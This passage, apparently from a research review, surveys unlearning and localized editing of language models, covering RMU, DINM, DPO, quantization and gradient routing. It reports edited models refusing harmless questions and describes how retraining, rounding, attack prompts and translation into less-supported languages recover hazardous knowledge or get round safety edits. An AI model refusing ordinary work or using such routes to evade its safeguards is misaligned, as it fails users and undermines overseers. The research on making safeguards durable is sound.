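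Document training seems to have worked more because the documents were varied than because it changed more of the model. Slocum and colleagues also trained very small adapters, in which the change to each matrix had rank one, like a ROME edit. These did much worse after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. Models trained only on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the fact indirectly. An edit optimized to produce one sentence may therefore be shallow because of its objective rather than its size.

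Even a deep belief of this kind does not erase what the model knew before. After training on the cake documents, Qwen3 32B mentioned in its written reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F. Such training would be enough to correct a model's everyday behavior, but not to keep a dangerous fact from someone determined to extract it.

### Inspecting the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for the knowledge in the weights after unlearning. They examined value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They multiplied each value vector by the matrix that turns internal vectors into words, which gave a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in Llama 2 7B, the highest-scoring tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic".

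Hong and colleagues call a vector with such a clear theme a *concept vector*. They found 105 in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B. To check that the model used each vector, they added noise to it and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed a lot and its answers about other concepts changed little.

They then applied several unlearning methods and compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after. The overlap in the table is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The other columns show how closely the wording of Llama 2's answers matched that of its original answers, where 1 means identical. Ideally, the match would be low for the target concept and high for other concepts.

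| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Match on the target concept | Match on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient Difference and NPO changed what the model wrote but barely changed the concept vectors. MEMIT, the only one of the three methods that edits located layers, changed the vectors more and did less harm to other answers.

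Damaging the vector destroyed the information in it but removed less of the model's knowledge than the first column suggests. The model's answers about the target concept stayed closer to the originals than with any other method in the table. Hong and colleagues think other weights probably hold some of the same knowledge, which is plausible because they changed only one of about 350,000 vectors.

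The result was stronger against prompts designed to get around unlearning. For ten concepts in Llama 2, damaging the vector kept the match on the target concept at or below 0.05, while the match on other concepts was 0.7 to 0.8. When the fine-tuning methods preserved other concepts equally well, their match on the target was more than 0.4 higher.

These prompts usually made the concept vectors more active, and the researchers concluded that the prompts bypass the suppression. But the prompts had a similar effect on the original model, so they may simply activate the concept more strongly with or without suppression.

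The benchmark also favours targeted removal, because it includes only concepts that have a clear vector, and only when damaging that vector changes the model's answers about the concept. It shows that common unlearning methods can leave usable knowledge in place, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge is compact enough to remove this way. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) extends targeted removal by splitting MLP vectors into finer features and removing only those related to the target concept. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and improved robustness by up to 41% over leading erasure methods.

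### Hazardous knowledge and RMU

Retraining the model measures how much knowledge someone could recover more directly than inspecting its vectors does, because an intact vector may no longer affect the model's answers and a destroyed one may have copies elsewhere. Much of this work uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 4,157 four-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about topics close to dangerous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, so that publishing the test wouldn't help an attacker.

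The same work introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which developed into RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model to produce useless activations when it reads hazardous text and normal ones when it reads anything else. At a chosen layer, it minimizes two quantities together:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h_{\text{original}} \rVert^2$$

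Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far the activation should move along it. The first quantity applies to hazardous text and the second to ordinary text. CUT used a more specific direction, the difference between the model's activations when it is told it is a novice in a hazardous subject and when it is told it is an expert.

CUT updates only three neighbouring layers, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as acting within a small window of MLP layers. These changes are local, but nobody first traces the hazardous knowledge to those layers.

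CUT lowered Zephyr 7B's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's general knowledge score on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT was less precise on closely related subjects, since the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations, which did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the method does more than hide knowledge. But the method works by scrambling the activations, which are all that a probe can read. The weights that used to produce the knowledge may be largely unchanged.

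### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model relearns a removed fact after brief retraining, it may have kept the fact, or it may have learned it again from the retraining data. Researchers can measure how fast it relearns, but it is hard to say how fast would be too fast. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by never retraining the model on the facts they test:

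1. They choose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (set T).
3. They test it on the remaining fifth (set V).

The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so the retraining can't teach the model the answers in V, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers of that type. If the model does well on V, the answers must have been in its weights before the retraining.

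The researchers checked this with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after the same retraining}}$$

If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model scores 63%, the recovery rate is 90% (63/70). Even if all the knowledge were gone, the rate would be about 36% (25/70), because guessing would still score 25%.

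Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, RMU, Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tried to remove three sets of facts that the model had learned in ordinary training: years of historical events, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

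On the historical years, retraining brought back most of the forgotten answers even after the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

In another experiment, they made a model unlearn facts that they knew it still stored. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. This could only override the stored birthdays, not remove them, because the layers that held them could not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test can therefore detect a known override, even one that applies to only some people's birthdays.

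The results for birthdays were different when all the layers could change throughout. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, only slightly better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result calls for caution about experiments such as LACUNA, which plant facts in a finished model. An unlearning method that works on planted facts may fail on older knowledge.

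A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it remained. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Methods such as ROME write each change under a separate key for one subject, so a series of ROME edits might pass the test without having erased anything. However, the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained on one set of edits also reversed many others, so separate edits can share a weakness.

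### When rounding cancels an edit

Before releasing a model, companies often quantize it, which means rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. This rounding can unintentionally undo unlearning. On the number line below, the permitted values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The colons mark the midpoints, where a weight starts rounding to the next value.

```
0.2       0.25      0.3       0.35      0.4
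|---------:---------|---------:---------|
                      A B         C
```

Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.32. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization cancels the change. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.37 instead, it rounds to 0.4 and the change survives.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then quantized the model to 4 bits per weight, which allows 16 values. The typical change that unlearning made to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between those values. For methods that had substantially lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity test, quantization reversed part of the drop, raising accuracy by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. The methods whose effects survived quantization had mostly changed the model very little to begin with. Sadhu and colleagues also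 cite an earlier study in which quantization restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

Rounding doesn't cancel every small change, though. A weight just below the midpoint between two rounding levels needs only a tiny increase to round up instead of down, which changes its rounded value by a full step. If the weights are spread evenly between midpoints, an update 50 times smaller than the spacing will change the rounded value of about one weight in 50, or about 160 million weights in a model with 8 billion. This may be why compression reversed only part of the unlearning in these experiments.

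The researchers' own method, MANSU, is a located edit. It traces which MLP layers contribute most to the hazardous answers and trains about 3% of the model's weights there, avoiding those that matter most for other knowledge. It then enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest gap to that size. After compression, the model's biosecurity score fell by another 4 points instead of rising, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original.

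The edit probably survives because of the enlargement in the last step, rather than because the knowledge was located first. The researchers calculate that concentrating the update would be enough only if it changed fewer than 0.001% of the weights. MANSU changes thousands of times more than that, so it needs the enlargement, which would work equally well on weights chosen at random. The enlargement is also less certain to work than Sadhu and colleagues suggest, because the 16 permitted values are unevenly spaced. A weight in one of the wider gaps could move by the width of the narrowest gap and still round back.

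The researchers compared edits to the traced layers with edits to random layers of the same size, at the same level of forgetting. After each edit, they traced the model again and measured how much the original pathway had changed relative to its original strength. The score was 1.14 for edits to the traced layers and 0.74 for edits to random ones. An edit inside a pathway tends to change that pathway more, so the higher score doesn't show that the knowledge is harder to recover. Retraining both models and comparing how much of it returns would test that.

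### Predicting which edits will last

One proposal for predicting whether an edit will last, without attacking the model, is to measure how far unlearning has moved the weights, on the theory that a model further from the original is harder to restore. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that it matters more which weights moved, since random damage also moves a model a long way.

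They call a weight forget-critical if it is large and its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{retain}}}{x_j^{\text{forget}}}$$

Here $x_j$ measures how active input $j$ is on each set (a small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero). For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input has an activity of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set gets a forget score of 2 and a retain score of 0.125. The forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, compares both sets of scores with the squared changes to the weights, $D$:

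$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Durability is high when unlearning changes mainly the weights critical to the knowledge being removed and spares those that matter for everything else. Such edits should last because training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so retraining on unrelated text hardly changes a weight whose input is inactive on that text. This protection weakens if the retraining data include forgotten material, which activates those inputs again.

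Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models, using facts about invented authors. They retrained each version on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

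This is a clear advantage over distance, but FRAG seems mainly to distinguish pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, from fine-tuning, which changes nearly all of them slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it separates fine-tuning methods only coarsely. In their average results, RMU had the highest FRAG of the four fine-tuning methods on both models, yet more knowledge came back after RMU than after any of the others.

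They also used the idea to remove knowledge, by pruning the weights that are most important for the knowledge to be forgotten and least important for the retain set. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-weight Llama model. Extraction strength is higher when the model can complete more of a forgotten answer by itself.

| Method | Extraction strength after unlearning | After retraining | General usefulness after unlearning |
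|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| Forget-retain pruning, gentler setting | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The least knowledge came back in the first pruned model, but that model lost about a third of its usefulness. The gentler setting left the model about as useful as NPO did, and less knowledge returned than after NPO, so the durability doesn't come only from damage to the model.

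Pruning hazardous knowledge still substantially reduced general performance, lowering the MMLU score of Qwen2.5 14B from 79% to 67%, while RMU left it almost unchanged. But the effect of pruning lasted longer. It lowered the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 58% to 43%, and the score stayed there after retraining on unrelated data. With RMU, retraining raised the score from 48% back to 55%.

This supports careful targeting, but with a different way of choosing weights from tracing. The weights to target are large ones whose inputs are active on the knowledge to be removed and quiet otherwise. A weight on the main path to an answer could fail this test if the model also uses that path for many harmless facts. The results also fit those of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, who found that the choice of weights mattered when they reset them.

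### Large and small directions in the activations

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied directions in a model's activations instead of individual weights. They recorded the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

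Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components. Retraining the model also reversed these changes most easily, with recovery often above 90%. Changes along minor components were much more likely to remain.

A simplified mathematical model of training explains the difference. It predicts that the share of a change that retraining reverses is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

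where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $cT = 1$, a component with a variance of 4 recovers about 98% of the way, while one with a variance of 0.04 recovers about 4%. The dominant components carry features that many examples share, so retraining on almost any related example pushes them back.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which concentrates the changes in the minor ones. They combined this with existing methods and applied Deeb and Roger's test to WMDP cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing each MLP layer's output away from its original direction. CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant components out of the weight updates.

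| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Targeting minor components in the loss had very little effect by itself. The large improvement came from CIR, and adding the new loss lowered the score after retraining by a further 5.6 points. CIR also keeps the update away from dominant components, so the results still support the general idea of avoiding them, but they suggest that filtering the weight updates matters more than changing the loss. With the best combination, the model scored only about 7 points above guessing after retraining and lost almost no general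 knowledge. This is a much better trade-off than pruning achieved on Qwen, although the two studies used different models and retraining tests.

The targets in this case are directions along which the activations vary little, and the weights that produce them may be spread over many layers. A strong signal is therefore not a good reason to choose a target, since a large, widely shared direction may be the easiest place to interrupt an answer and also the easiest to restore. Causal tracing selects sites by how much of the answer they bring back, which does not show that a change there would last. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether it tends to pick out large, widely shared directions.

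## Edits aimed at toxic and harmful behaviour

Most of the evidence on localized edits comes from editing facts, and the methods depend on how facts are structured. ROME, for example, needs a single subject and a single new answer. A harmful request may be several sentences long and have no clear subject, and a model could decline it in many ways. An edit to behaviour must also specify when the behaviour should change, since a model that refuses everything is useless.

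A model may depend on different layers for what to do and when to do it. Ramnauth and Scassellati, who found that late layers were the best place to train new facts, also taught Llama 3.1 8B rules that called for a certain response in certain situations. Training only late layers taught the response slightly better than training only middle layers (93% against 88%). But models trained in the middle layers were much better at withholding the response when the rule didn't apply (86% against 64%), and this advantage appeared in all five models tested. These experiments trained small added weights instead of making located edits, but they give some reason to doubt that a behaviour has a single best layer.

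### Tracing toxicity in GPT-2 XL

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapted causal tracing to toxic text. They collected 1,298 prompts that look fairly harmless but usually lead GPT-2 XL to write something toxic. They split each prompt into phrases, scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier, and treated the most toxic phrase as if it were the subject of a fact. They then ran the standard causal trace on that phrase, with the first token of the toxic continuation as the answer to restore.

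For most prompts, the first six of the model's 48 layers had the largest effect. Facts in the same model had been traced to later layers, around layer 15. Toxicity may depend on earlier layers than facts do, but the difference could also come from how the researchers chose the phrase.

They then used a MEMIT-style edit to make the toxic phrase lead to a stock refusal. The table shows the results of editing several layers at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here the prompts, so lower is better.

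| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78 |
| Traced layers | 53.4% | 106 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133 |
| Random layers from the whole model | 28.6% | 106 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing the traced ones. This resembles what Hase and colleagues found for facts, but part of the reduction came from damage to the model's writing. After one random edit, the model kept repeating the words "provocative prompts". On about 100 of the prompts, an automatic grader gave the text a coherence score of 2.73 after random edits and 3.29 after edits to the traced layers. The researchers don't report averaging the multi-layer random results over several choices of layers, so the 28.6% figure may depend heavily on which layers they picked.

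Das and colleagues also tried deletion, which makes the toxic word less likely instead of inserting a replacement. On the same 100 or so prompts, deletion at the traced layers left 22% of continuations toxic, compared with 31% after an ordinary edit there, and raised coherence to 3.82. Deletion at random early layers left 19% toxic but produced slightly less coherent text, so tracing seems to have made the text somewhat more coherent but also somewhat more toxic.

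As with Hase and colleagues' Fact Erasure edits, "deletion" here describes the training's goal, not necessarily its effect. Das and colleagues did not retrain the edited models to see whether the toxicity returned. They also tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited, which makes the 53% left by the traced edits look worse.

### Choosing a "toxic" layer from two answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, avoided the need for a subject by comparing whole answers. Their method is called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). It requires only one harmful prompt, one safe answer and one unsafe answer:

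1. Run the model on each answer and record its internal state, $h_\ell$, after every layer $\ell$.
2. Choose the layer where the two states are furthest apart, which the researchers call the toxic layer:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert$$

3. Train the second MLP matrix in that layer for a few steps to make the safe answer more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question.

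SafeEdit, the benchmark built to test DINM, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals. The tests after a single edit used other questions, other attack prompts, and the original question without an attack prompt. The share of safe answers to these new inputs rose from 44% to 87% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47% to 97% for Mistral 7B.

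DINM also adds a short instruction to every prompt, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. The next table separates the effects of the instruction, the edit and the choice of layer. It shows the average share of safe answers across the edited prompt and the four kinds of new input.

| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 46% |
| Added instruction, no edit | 65% | 72% |
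| Added instruction, random layer edited | 80% | 68% |
| Added instruction, located layer edited | 89% | 97% |

On Mistral, the instruction alone accounts for about half of the improvement, and editing a random layer made the model slightly less safe than not editing it. But editing the located layer beat editing a random one by 29 percentage points, far more than the usual gain from tracing when editing facts. This is the best evidence that locating a behaviour can help an edit succeed.

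It is less clear what DINM locates, because a large distance between two states shows only that the layer distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones, not that training stored the harmful behaviour there. The residual stream also accumulates every layer's contribution, so the distance may tend to grow with depth, and DINM might mostly be choosing late layers. A comparison with random late layers would test this. In both models, the located edits also made the text less fluent than the random edits did, so some of the extra "safe" answers may just be incoherent.

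Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the toxic region, while ordinary safety training bypasses it. They used a probe to measure the toxicity of the weights in the chosen layer. DINM reduced this toxicity by 2.72%, and ordinary training hardly changed it. DINM did not change the activations entering those weights.

The unchanged activity is uninformative because DINM edits nothing before that point in the model. The 2.72% reduction is too small for erasure to explain such a large change in behaviour, and seems more consistent with an override. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as hypothetical and say that DINM removes toxicity only to a certain extent.

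### When a "safe" answer is a broken one

Wang and colleagues noticed that edited models sometimes refused harmless requests. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, the models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. The researchers judged the damage relatively minor, mainly because scores on trivia questions and article summaries fell only modestly.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test. It gave models harmless instructions before and after editing and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, out of 100. After DINM edits, the score was 66 for a version of Mistral 7B, 14 for Llama 2 7B Chat and only 4 for Llama 3 8B. Yet Llama 3's trivia score fell only from 64.8 to 63.0. The original tests therefore missed most of the damage to how the model responds to ordinary users.

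The safety scores have a similar problem, because a safety classifier passes repetitive text such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." that contains nothing harmful. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, applied DINM to six models and checked for repetition as well as unsafe answers. On 50 test prompts, a strong setting of DINM almost eliminated unsafe answers, but three of the models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B) produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 7B stayed safe without noticeable repetition.

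Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers, so Dong and colleagues count both as failures and choose each model's settings to minimize the total. This correction is sensible, and it means the answers counted as safe in a reported safety rate of 97% could include a lot of useless text.

Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, tries to separate changing how a model responds from deciding when to apply that change. It keeps the original MLP matrix and adds an edited copy. A simple classifier uses the model's internal state to send only prompts that appear harmful through the copy. With the classifier, Llama 3 8B blocked 98% of attacks and had a similarity score of 95 on harmless instructions. Without it, the similarity score was 7.

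The classifier evidently accounts for nearly all the improvement on harmless requests. But ToxEdit keeps the original weights and switches between them and the edited copy, so it works more like a filter inside the model than erasure.

### What preference training leaves behind

Developers more often reduce toxicity with preference training, which adjusts a model so that the better of two responses becomes more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model.

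They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's final-layer activations, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors in the MLP layers that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of the closest matches promoted swear words or insults.

DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. The training made tiny changes to weights in many earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic vectors less often.

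Lee and colleagues then made just seven of the toxic vectors easier to activate in the trained model. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before DPO. In the terms used for factual edits, DPO had overridden the toxic behaviour, and the override was spread over many weights even though it avoided only a few toxic vectors.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that editing those few vectors directly would be enough. The researchers applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the levels that DPO had produced. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

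It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons pushed the model away from toxicity after DPO, and the others pushed it slightly towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell by about as much as with DPO, and by more in two of the four models.

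Both studies found that DPO leaves most of the model's original mechanisms in place. They differ on how much of DPO's effect depends on a few toxic neurons, and results from the larger models suggest that this share is small. Editing a few neurons, or a single matrix as in DINM, probably couldn't remove toxicity from these models, but it could still override it.

### One direction can depend on many weights

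There is also evidence that toxicity is compact in the same models. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from Llama's final-layer activations, its toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.335, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. A single direction in the activations therefore accounts for a large part of the behaviour, even though the 256 most toxic neurons account for very little of DPO's effect.

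These results are compatible because a direction describes activations, and many weights can contribute to it. If $d$ is the toxic direction, $v_i$ is the value vector of neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is that neuron's activity, then the MLP layers add a toxic signal of

$$d \cdot \sum_i m_i v_i = \sum_i m_i\,(d \cdot v_i)$$

The left side is one number along one direction, while the right side has a term for every neuron. Suppose 100,000 neurons each contribute 0.0001 to the signal, for a total of 10. Subtracting 10 along $d$ removes the whole signal, but removing a hundred of the neurons lowers it only to 9.99. An engineer would therefore have to change a great many weights to remove the signal, even though it lies along a single direction.

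Other behaviours also seem to depend on simple features of the activations. ToxEdit's classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts with a flat boundary, using the activations at one position in one layer. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 2 7B Chat labelled "jailbreak removed" scored 0.05 for unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 0.92 for the original. An edit to the model's chat style left the score almost unchanged at 0.91. Dependence on such simple features can also make a safeguard easy to disable with a small change.

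Treating a behaviour as a single direction is probably a simplification, at least for toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, both Lee's group and Yang's found several directions for different kinds of toxic language. Yang's group also found that a neuron could push towards toxicity along one of these directions and away from it along another. An edit based on the average direction might therefore work well on swearing and poorly on, say, sexual content.

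### Edits that stop at the language border

A safety edit made in English should also work when someone asks the same question in Hindi. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested this with factual edits. They edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and checked whether it preferred the new answer to the old one in other languages. With the AlphaEdit method on the CounterFact dataset, the model preferred the new answer in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

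The formula for a ROME edit helps explain the gap, because a translated subject has a different key. If $k_{\text{en}}$ is the key for a subject in English, $k_{\text{other}}$ is its key in another language and $C$ is again the covariance of the keys, the translated subject receives this share of the change:

$$\alpha = \frac{k_{\text{en}}^\top C^{-1} k_{\text{other}}}{k_{\text{en}}^\top C^{-1} k_{\text{en}}}$$

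At the layer they edited, the share averaged 21% for German, 9% for Chinese, 2.5% for Hindi and 1.5% for Urdu.

A stronger signal would not solve the problem, because the change also points in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues compared the change made by an English edit with the change that an edit in the other language would have made, and split the latter into parts parallel and perpendicular to the English change. In all four languages, the perpendicular part, which a stronger English edit cannot supply, was about 0.9 times as large as the entire English change.

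The researchers then trained the model to represent translated subjects more alike. The share of the change that reached the Hindi key rose from 2.5% to 62%, but ROME edits succeeded about as often in Hindi as before. Success rose in Urdu and Chinese and fell in German. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact didn't close the gap either. The part at right angles was still nearly 0.8 of the English change, so better localization would not be enough to make these edits transfer.

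The geometry only partly explains why English edits performed worse than edits made in the target language. The size of the mismatch correlated weakly with the size of that performance gap, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22. Verma and colleagues did not test safety edits, though they warn that a safety fix might fail in the same way.

Dong and colleagues tested safety edits across languages, using 100 harmful prompts in English and eight other languages. For most models, edits made in English did little to prevent unsafe answers in the other languages. The main exception was again Qwen2 7B with DINM. Repeating the DINM edit in each language worked consistently only on Qwen2 7B. It was much less effective on the other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages.

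These results matter because users can easily translate their requests. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which translating unsafe requests into less widely supported languages made models much more likely to comply. A developer who tested a safety edit only in English could miss the failures that users are most likely to find.

### Safety edits among other edits

A model may also lose its safeguards through edits unrelated to safety. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested several editing methods on several models and found that a few dozen edits were enough to compromise safety, even in safety-trained models. It also concludes that most existing methods are suitable only for a few dozen updates.

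How many edits a model can take before its refusals weaken depends on the editing method and the test. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, for example, Llama 3 8B's refusal score held up for about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits. A developer who regularly corrects facts by editing would still need to retest the model's safety, because refusals can get worse even when the edited facts are correct.

Safety edits can also interfere with one another. Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit models for ten harmful prompts, one at a time, and tested all ten after each edit. Llama 2 7B was the only model whose failures fell steadily as the edits accumulated. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became increasingly repetitive, and Ministral 8B gave more unsafe answers. Even Qwen2 7B got worse after more than eight edits. The researchers tried only one random set of ten prompts in one order, but a dependable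 method should not fail on such a small set.

This is a problem for the most common-sense argument for using located edits as safeguards. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) proposes that developers use model editing to respond quickly to new threats between rounds of safety training, which would continue to provide the broad protections. Edits used this way would not have to last for ever, but new threats keep arriving, so the edits would have to accumulate without damaging the model or one another. The experiments with DINM suggest that a developer who tried this with DINM could run into problems within the first ten fixes. The experiments used open-weight models in a laboratory, so they don't show whether any developer relies on such edits in a product.

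## Training methods that confine knowledge to removable weights

A located edit is made to a finished model, after training has determined where the knowledge is stored. During training, a developer can instead steer hazardous knowledge into a small, chosen set of weights and delete those weights afterwards. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used this kind of steering in *LACUNA* to plant personal details at known locations. The method works as a safeguard only if very little of the hazardous knowledge ends up in other weights.

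### Gradient routing

Training computes gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on an example. Normally, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made this depend on what the example is about:

1. Label the training text on the topic to be removed, such as virology.
2. Choose a region of the model, such as a few extra neurons in some MLP layers, to hold the topic.
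3. Run the model on the text and compute the gradients as usual.
4. Multiply the gradients by a mask before changing any weights. For labelled text, the mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. For all other text, it is 1 everywhere.
5. After training, delete the region, then train the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

In its simplest form, the update to a weight $w$ after example $z$ is

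$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_w(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $m_w(z)$ is the mask. The mask affects only what the model learns. The whole model still helps to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, and the researchers wanted to make the model bad at those. When every such story was labelled, leaving them all out of training held up best against later retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than leaving out the labelled ones did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

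The researchers also trained a 0.7-billion-weight model and routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged the model more on ordinary web text than on virology. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text and some retraining on two virology documents, the error on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The gap hardly changed when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the deletion had affected more than those tokens. However, retraining on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can recover the knowledge.

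### Why unlabelled text follows

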